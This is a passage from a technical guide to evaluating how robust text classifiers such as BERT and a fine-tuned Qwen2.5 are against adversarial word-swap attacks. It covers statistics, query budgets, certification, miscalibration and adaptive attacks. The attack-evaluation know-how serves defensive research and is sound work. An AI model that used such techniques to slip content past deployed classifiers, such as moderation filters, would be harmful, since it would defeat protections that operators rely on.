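Suppose that 75 of 1,000 texts fail without the defence and 45 fail with it, and that 35 texts fail both times. Then 40 texts fail only without the defence ($b = 40$) and 10 fail only with it ($c = 10$). The gap is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.70 points, compared with 1.06 if the pairing is ignored. If the defence had no effect, each of these 50 texts would be equally likely to fail only with it or only without it, and a split at least as favourable to the defence as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 80,000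 trials. Hauser's table doesn't include the overlap, so readers can't do this calculation for the published results. The two classifiers may also get different texts right before the attack, in which case the paired comparison needs to use the texts that both got right.

To compare whole curves, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 texts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes both curves from their stored results. Doing this many times gives a range for the gap at every threshold and shows how often the curves still cross. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses 1,000 such resamples to compare text classifiers, followed by paired t-tests. The range of the resampled gaps is a safer guide than a t-test that treats each resample as a new observation, because with enough resamples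 almost any difference would be significant in such a test.

None of this accounts for chance in training, which affects a classifier's robustness through its random starting values and the order of its training texts. To study this, Morris and colleagues made two enlarged versions of a training set of 9,595 short film reviews. One added 7,382 adversarial examples that TextFooler had produced from these reviews, and the other added 825 from the stricter TFAdjusted. They trained five BERT models on the original set and five on each enlarged set, each with a different random seed, and attacked every model with both methods on 1,000 test reviews.

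Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness from training on either set of examples. After-attack accuracy varied a lot between seeds, and even between stages of the same training run. Jin's group had reported in 2019 that training on TextFooler's examples made classifiers more robust. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's group may have trained one model on each set and happened to get a good one. The Morris result covers only one dataset and one kind of model, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, and the later method Hauser's group tested did help.

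Variation between seeds can easily exceed the sampling error. If after-attack accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the difference between two defences has a standard error of about 7 points with one model each, and about 3 points when averaged over five seeds each. Attacking more texts doesn't reduce the error due to seeds.

The spread reported with a result may cover only one source of random variation. Hauser's group give 0.99% ± 0.17 for both defences together on news at the strictest setting, but the 0.17 comes from repeating the random word replacement ten times. It leaves out variation from retraining and the sampling error, which is 0.31 points for 1,000 texts at that rate. Wang and Lin's main tables give one figure per defence, with no spread between seeds. TTSO++ beats the method it is based on by 1.6 points with BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, which is about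 one standard error for independent samples of 1,821 texts. Both methods lead the other defences by a large margin, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Accuracy without an attack

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the classifier get fragile texts wrong before the attack begins. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 texts right and an attack fools it on 190 of them, a success rate of 20%. A defence then makes it misclassify 70 of those 190 texts even without an attack. The attack now fools it on the other 120 of the 880 texts it gets right, so the success rate drops to 13.6%. The curve has improved, but the classifier still gets the same 760 texts right after the attack, and it now gets 70 more wrong when there is no attack.

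After-attack accuracy avoids this error, but it also depends on the accuracy before the attack, usually called clean accuracy. For this reason, *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of image defences, uses the attack success rate instead, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025) consider the area under an accuracy curve unfair for comparing models with different clean accuracies. Reporting clean accuracy next to the success curve solves both problems, since readers can calculate after-attack accuracy from the two.

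Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their benchmark because, in preliminary tests, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B had lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered texts) than BERT and similar models. A low attack success rate would therefore have given a misleading impression of the generative models.

Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $a$ of incoming texts comes from attackers, a classifier with clean accuracy $A$ and attack success rate $S$ has an overall accuracy of

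$$A(1 - aS)$$

In Hauser's tests on news, augmentation with post-processing lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 93.84%. The defended system becomes more accurate overall than the undefended one once attacks make up about 0.9% of texts, using the success rates at the loosest setting, or about 12%, using those at the strictest. These break-even points assume that the figures for post-processing are accurate, although nobody attacked the whole system. They also use the clean accuracy measured with a word limit of 0.50, and the loss may be smaller at 0.80. Augmentation alone raised clean accuracy on news slightly, to 94.82%.

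Post-processing without augmentation lowered clean accuracy on news by 6.7 points, to 87.89%. At the strictest setting, attacking every text would lower the undefended classifier's accuracy by 7.1 points. Even if every incoming text were attacked, the defence would therefore have to stop nearly all the attacks to match the undefended classifier's accuracy.

### Which part of the curve deserves weight

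A crossing or a large gap between curves matters only where the successful examples still have their original meaning and label. If people accept a share $v(\tau)$ of the successful examples at threshold $\tau$, the rate of valid successes is $v(\tau)\,S(\tau)$. In the film-review tests by Zhou's group, loosening the USE limit from 0.95 to 0.90 added about 21 points to the raw success rate but only about 9 to the valid one. Small gaps at strict thresholds therefore deserve more weight than their size suggests.

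Suppose, for illustration, that in Hauser's news results people would accept 10% of the examples against the undefended classifier at the loosest setting and 80% at the strictest. At the loosest setting, the rate of valid successes is then 8.9%. Augmentation leaves a raw rate of 55.6%, so all of those valid examples could still succeed, and the gap of 33 points might consist entirely of rewritings that people would reject. At the strictest setting, the valid rate is 6.0% and augmentation leaves a raw rate of only 4.5%. Even if every remaining example is valid, the valid rate has fallen by 1.5 points. The 3-point gap at the strictest setting is therefore better evidence for the defence than the 33-point gap at the loosest.

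Researchers need to measure the share of valid examples separately for each classifier, because a defence can change it. An attack on a defended classifier may need more swaps to succeed and may produce worse text at the same similarity score, so ratings collected for the undefended classifier could make the defence look weaker than it is. Human ratings of examples from narrow bands of similarity, such as 0.90 to 0.92, are also more informative than ratings of all examples above a threshold, because the better examples near 1 can hide the point at which people stop accepting the rewritings.

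## When a low curve reflects a weak attack

Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by submitting the text and seeing the classifier get it wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Attacks use better search methods than random testing, but they still try only a tiny share of the possible rewritings.

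The success-versus-strength curve can be low because the classifier is robust or because the attack searched badly, and the plot looks the same either way.

### Attack bounds and certified bounds

As long as the examples it finds are valid, an attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness but can't underestimate it. Certified methods err in the other direction. They prove that no rewriting in a defined set changes the classifier's answer, and they leave a text uncertified if the proof fails, even if the text is in fact safe. For the same set of permitted rewritings, the two results bracket the truth:

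$$\text{attack success rate} \;\le\; \text{true failure rate} \;\le\; 1 - \text{certified share}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of the texts that the classifier initially gets right, and a proof rules out failure on another 35%. The true failure rate on these texts is then between 40% and 65%, because the status of the remaining 25% is unknown.

Word lists lend themselves to such proofs. Take a toy classifier that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In "superb quiet film", the attacker may use these words:

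- "superb" (2.0), "excellent" (1.7) or "terrific" (1.4)
- "quiet" (0.1), "calm" (0.2) or "muted" (−0.4)
- "film" (0.0) or "movie" (−0.1)

The lowest possible total is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.9, so all 18 versions are positive. The proof needs only the lowest weight at each position, so the work grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations.

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. It computes the lowest and highest value each number in one layer can take, then uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case at the final layer, the method certifies the text. The ranges are usually too wide because the method assumes every number can take its worst value at once, even if no single text would produce that combination. Morris and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Huang and colleagues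 that uses this technique for changes within a given edit distance.

A similarity threshold defines a set of texts that is much harder to handle in a proof. Whether "muted" is allowed at one position depends on the words at all the others and on a sentence encoder, which is itself a neural network. A proof would have to cover the encoder and the classifier together, and show that no text with a similarity score of at least $\tau$ fools the classifier.

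Such a guarantee might not be desirable. Herel's "so good" and "so bad" sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.90 under USE, so a classifier certified to give the same answer down to that score would have to get one of them wrong. Edit distance has the same problem, since "not funny" and "now funny" differ by one letter. Word lists avoid it if they are sound.

A word-list certificate can still give an upper bound on a similarity curve. If an attack takes all its replacements from the certified lists, its success rate can't exceed 1 − certified share at any $\tau$, because adding a similarity limit only removes rewritings. This bound is the same at every threshold, so it is least informative at strict thresholds, where the true curve is lowest.

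Certification also has drawbacks. In the image benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the one certified classifier for small photographs classified 66.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the undefended one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* noted in 2019 that the estimated robustness of the best uncertified defences was often orders of magnitude better than that of certified ones. It also pointed out that a proof about specific test examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones.

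### A better search under the same rules

Without a certificate, the main way to test whether an attack searched well is to search again by another method. Morris and colleagues did this when they compared TextFooler and GeneticAttack on short film reviews, with the same limits on both searches. TextFooler's search is greedy: it changes one word at a time and never goes back to revise a change. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, combines the more promising ones and makes further random changes, so it can drop an early change that doesn't lead to a successful attack.

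Genetic search gained 3.9 percentage points under the loose limits and 1.4 under the strict ones, but it used more than 40 times as many queries. It also changed slightly fewer words on average (17.2% against 18.9% under the loose limits, 11.0% against 11.1% under the strict ones), so heavier rewriting doesn't explain the extra successes.

The gaps are less certain than they look. Each attack ran on 1,000 reviews, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points under the loose limits and 1.4 under the strict ones. The strict gap is itself 1.4 points and could easily be chance. The paper also gives two success rates, 91.1% and 86.6%, for what appears to be the same greedy attack with the same loose limits. That 4.5-point difference is larger than the gain from genetic search.

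Still, two quite different searches found about the same number of adversarial examples under the strict limits, which makes it less likely that the greedy search missed many. There could be other examples that both searches tend to miss, such as texts where several swaps work only in combination.

### Success against search effort

A researcher can also increase the effort of a single attack and see whether its success rate is still rising. Dong and colleagues did this with a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. They held the permitted change fixed, usually at 8/255 per pixel for small photographs, and allowed up to 20,000 queries for attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores.

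This curve shows differences between classifiers that end at the same accuracy. If one falls to zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100, both have adversarial examples for every image, but the attack needs more computation to find them for the second. Dong's group call the second more resistant to the attack, though its worst-case accuracy is no better.

For text, one long run is often enough to draw the whole curve. The researcher fixes $\tau$, records how many queries the attack took to first succeed on each text, and counts the texts on which it succeeded within each query budget. This works if the attack makes the same choices whatever its total budget.

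*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running an attack until the curve flattens, and doubling the number of iterations to check that it has. *LBA*, the 2026 paper on attacks with small query budgets, reports figures that clearly fail this test. It ran TextFooler against BERT classifiers with three query budgets per dataset, chosen around the average number of queries TextFooler needs.

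| Dataset | Average queries needed | Queries allowed | Success rate | Mean USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 110 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 13.7% / 51.9% / 73.2% | 0.885 / 0.861 / 0.851 |
| AG News | 255 | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16.1% / 36.2% / 55.9% | 0.957 / 0.927 / 0.901 |
| Yelp | 406 | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32.2% / 63.0% / 80.1% | 0.935 / 0.937 / 0.938 |
| IMDB | 733 | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40.3% / 66.0% / 75.0% | 0.983 / 0.973 / 0.968 |

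None of the four success rates has levelled off. On Yelp, raising the query budget from 200 to 600 increased success from 32% to 80%, while the average similarity of the successful examples stayed the same. A success-versus-similarity curve drawn from the 200-query run would make this classifier look far more robust than one drawn from the 600-query run.

TextFooler's first step explains much of this. It uses one query per word to rank the words by importance, and the Yelp reviews in these tests average 152 words. For a review of that length, a budget of 200 queries leaves 48 for trying replacements, fewer than the 50 candidates TextFooler may consider for a single word. On AG News the similarity falls as the budget grows, probably because the extra queries go to texts that need more swaps.

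A flat curve is weaker evidence of robustness for text classifiers than for image classifiers. An image attack can usually keep adjusting pixels, but TextFooler goes through the words once and stops, so its curve must flatten then, whether or not adversarial examples remain. Under the strict limits in the study by Morris's group, the greedy search used only 27 queries on average, so a limit of 10,000 would not have helped. Restarting the search and trying the words in a different order, or switching to a genetic search, would be a better test than raising the query limit on a search that has already finished.

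### Small query budgets in 2026

Attacks from 2026 often deliberately use few queries, because a real attacker may pay for each one and a stream of nearly identical texts may alert the operator. Many of these attacks also receive only the predicted label, without a confidence score, so each query provides less information.

Liang and colleagues gave PivotAttack 100 queries per text. It succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp reviews against BERT and 3.9% against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The successful examples against BERT had an average USE similarity of 0.995. These results don't show that BERT withstands nine in ten attacks at that similarity, because a stronger attack might succeed more often.

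The query budget is a more likely explanation for much of that result. Yelp reviews average 133 words, so a budget of 100 queries gave the attack less than one query per word. PivotAttack can spend up to 80 of those queries on finding the words that keep the prediction from changing, which can leave as few as 20 for trying replacements. It also starts by masking random words in a few copies of each text, and gives up if the label seems too stable. Those texts count as failed attacks even though PivotAttack never searched for an adversarial example. On film reviews, which average 18 words, the same budget gave success rates of 47.5% against BERT and 32.1% against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5.

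These figures are still useful to someone who runs a classifier and can block users after 100 queries. They describe success at a given similarity and query budget, so the plot's label should state the budget. Even with that limit, an attacker who trains a substitute classifier can search for adversarial texts on it without querying the real one, then submit only the results.

Other attacks use extra queries to raise similarity rather than to succeed more often. LBA replaces words at random until the label changes, then uses its remaining queries to move the text back towards the original. Against BERT on short film reviews, its success rate rose only from 90.7% at 50 queries to 94.6% at 150, while its average similarity rose from 0.848 to 0.874. For LeapAttack, an older attack that starts in the same way, average similarity rose from 0.774 to 0.866 over the same range.

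Without a similarity threshold, LBA's success rate is close to its plateau after 50 queries. At a threshold of 0.85, however, many texts that count as failures after 50 queries would count as successes after 150. The test for a plateau therefore has to use the success rate at the chosen $\tau$, which may take much longer to level off when the threshold is strict.

Two reported results for LeapAttack also differ widely at the same query budget. With 100 queries against BERT on short film reviews, *LBA* reports a success rate of 93.6%, while Liang's group report 37.6%. The adversarial examples in the first study changed 17.0% of the words on average, compared with 5.0% in the second. The two groups used different BERT classifiers and samples, but most of the gap probably comes from how much rewriting each allowed.

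### Confidence scores that mislead the search

A defence can also lower the curve by disrupting the attack's search for effective word swaps. TextFooler and similar attacks choose each swap by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this search can fail when the confidence scores are uninformative.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and then converts the logits into confidences that add up to 1. With two labels, the confidence in the first depends on its lead $m$ over the second and on a constant $T$, the temperature:

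$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

Ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$. A lower temperature pushes every confidence towards 0 or 1, and a very high one pushes them all towards 0.5. The predicted label depends only on whether $m$ is positive, so changing the temperature after training never changes the label. The next table gives a worked example using an invented film review.

| Text | Lead $m$ | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.1$ |
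|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.998 | 1.0000000 |
| After a mild swap | 5 | 0.993 | 1.0000000 |
| After a harsh swap | 3 | 0.953 | 1.0000000 |
| After two harsh swaps | −1 | 0.269 | 0.0000454 |

At $T = 1$, the attack can identify the harsh swap as the better first move. At $T = 0.1$, it can't distinguish between the first three texts, so it has nothing to guide its search until it happens to try a combination that flips the label. The combination in the last row flips the label in both versions.

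The paper attributes the effect to the narrow range of confidences, which gives the attack a noisy signal. With only two labels, exact confidences would rank the candidate swaps in the same order at any temperature, so rounding is probably the main cause. The researchers made one classifier so underconfident that its average confidence was 50.00007%. If the program stores confidences as 32-bit numbers, only about a dozen distinct values lie between that average and 50%.

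They tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, using TextAttack's default settings. They made the classifier overconfident by lowering its temperature after training. To undo the effect, they rescaled the classifier with the temperature that best fitted a set of labelled texts. They ran each attack on the rescaled classifier and submitted the resulting texts to the overconfident one. Accuracy before any attack was 89.0% throughout. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

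| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Overconfident | Overconfident, attack recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Making the classifier overconfident cut TextFooler's success rate from 80% to 39%, and recalibrating it fully restored the rate. The ordinary and overconfident classifiers give the same label to every possible text, so their ideal success-versus-strength curves are identical, and the apparent gain in robustness came entirely from the attack's search performing worse.

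Researchers can cause this by accident. The group applied DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from image research, to the same task. The classifier became almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, and its accuracy after TextFooler was 56.5%. That fell to 18.4% after recalibration, about the same as with no defence. The group traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales the gradients during training. When they added this step to another defence, ASCC, accuracy after TextFooler was 54.3% before recalibration and 15.1% after it, slightly worse than the ordinary classifier.

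Simple recalibration doesn't always work. It left the underconfident classifier's accuracy after TextFooler at 21.9%. Only a direct search for the temperature that maximizes the attack's success rate lowered it to 17.8%, and that search takes far more queries. Recalibration also needs the logits, or confidences precise enough to recover them.

Some gains remain after recalibration. Training at a temperature of 200, rather than changing the temperature afterwards, raised accuracy after a recalibrated TextFooler attack from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy without an attack by one point. This improvement is much smaller than the illusory ones. The same test would be worth running on TTSO++, the clear winner in Wang and Lin's benchmark, because it works by adjusting the classifier's confidence during training.

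### Randomised defences

Defences that add randomness mislead the search because the same text can get a different confidence each time. The classifier may replace random words, drop some, or add noise to its internal values. If an attack compares two candidates using one query each, the difference in confidence is partly random.

A swap may lower the average confidence by 0.02 on a classifier whose confidence varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one query before the swap with one after will show a fall only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging 100 queries on each side raises this to 92%. An attack with an ordinary query budget will usually miss this useful swap, because finding it reliably takes 100 times as many queries.

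Dong and colleagues measured how large the effect can be on images. They tested a defence called random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Its accuracy was 86.1% without an attack. When attacks could change the image by at most 8/255, its accuracy was 79.7% against one attack that estimates its direction from queries and 48.6% against another. Under the same limit, an attack with full access to the network, which averaged the gradient over the randomness, reduced accuracy to 23.5%. The defence's true accuracy at that limit is therefore at most 23.5%.

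*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests first holding the random choices fixed and checking that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, the randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself probably needs repair. Once the attack succeeds, the researcher can restore the randomness and have the attack average several queries at each step.

If a classifier can give different answers to the same text, a paper also needs to define what counts as a successful attack. When a classifier gets a rewritten text wrong 30% of the time, a single submission will usually fail, but an attacker who can submit the text ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. Testing each finished text many times gives its error rate, which readers can use to calculate the chance of success with one submission or several.

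### Checks on the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several checks for images that also work for text with changes. One is to remove the attacker's limits and see whether success approaches 100%. Image attacks have only one limit to remove, but for text the check has to lift the similarity threshold, the word limits, the stop-word list and any cap on changed words. The strict attack by Morris's group still succeeded on just 28.7% of short film reviews when only its sentence limit was removed.

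This check catches only gross faults, because even a poor search can succeed when almost any change to the text is allowed. Running the same attack on the undefended classifier, at the similarity thresholds that matter, also helps. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

Another check is that more effort should never reduce success. A longer run can't do worse if it continues the shorter one, but it can if the attack makes random choices or divides its budget in advance, as PivotAttack does. Liang and colleagues report 16.8% success on Yelp with 100 queries in one table and 15.2% with 300 in another. They don't name the classifier in the second table, and the gap is only about one standard error, so the drop may not be real. Counting every success found at any smaller budget, under the same limits, prevents such drops.

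Combining attacks text by text, as for the success-versus-strength curve, helps most when the attacks would fail for different reasons. Four attacks that all rely on the confidence score would all fail against an overconfident classifier. An attack that uses only the predicted label is unaffected by changes of temperature, so it complements TextFooler well. Adversarial examples found on a similar, undefended classifier also take little effort to add. In the miscalibration study, they reduced the accuracy of the DDi-AT classifier, though less than recalibration did.

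Random search is also useful. For images, it tries thousands of random noise patterns of the permitted size. For text, the program can draw random combinations of permitted swaps and keep those that pass $\tau$. After each success, it looks only for texts with a higher similarity. If random search finds examples that the main attack missed, the main attack should be improved.

One of the checks used for image attacks is much less reliable for text. An image attack that follows the gradient should beat one that only sends queries, and if it doesn't, the defence is probably hiding the gradient. In text, the gradient points towards a point in embedding space that may not correspond to any word, so a gradient attack can lose to a query attack even when the classifier isn't hiding its gradient.

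The most demanding requirement is an adaptive attack, one designed for and run against the complete defended system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that tests with attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited use, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Recalibration is a simple adaptive attack because it is designed to remove the reason the ordinary attack fails. Hauser's post-processing was never tested against an adaptive attack.

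For text, the complete system includes any spelling corrector, word filter or paraphrasing step in front of the classifier. The attack should send its queries through all of these steps to learn which changes survive. The similarity score should compare the original with the text the attacker submits, not the cleaned-up version that reaches the classifier. If the score used the cleaned-up version, a spelling corrector that turns "terribel" back into "terrible" would make the attacker's change seem smaller than it was.
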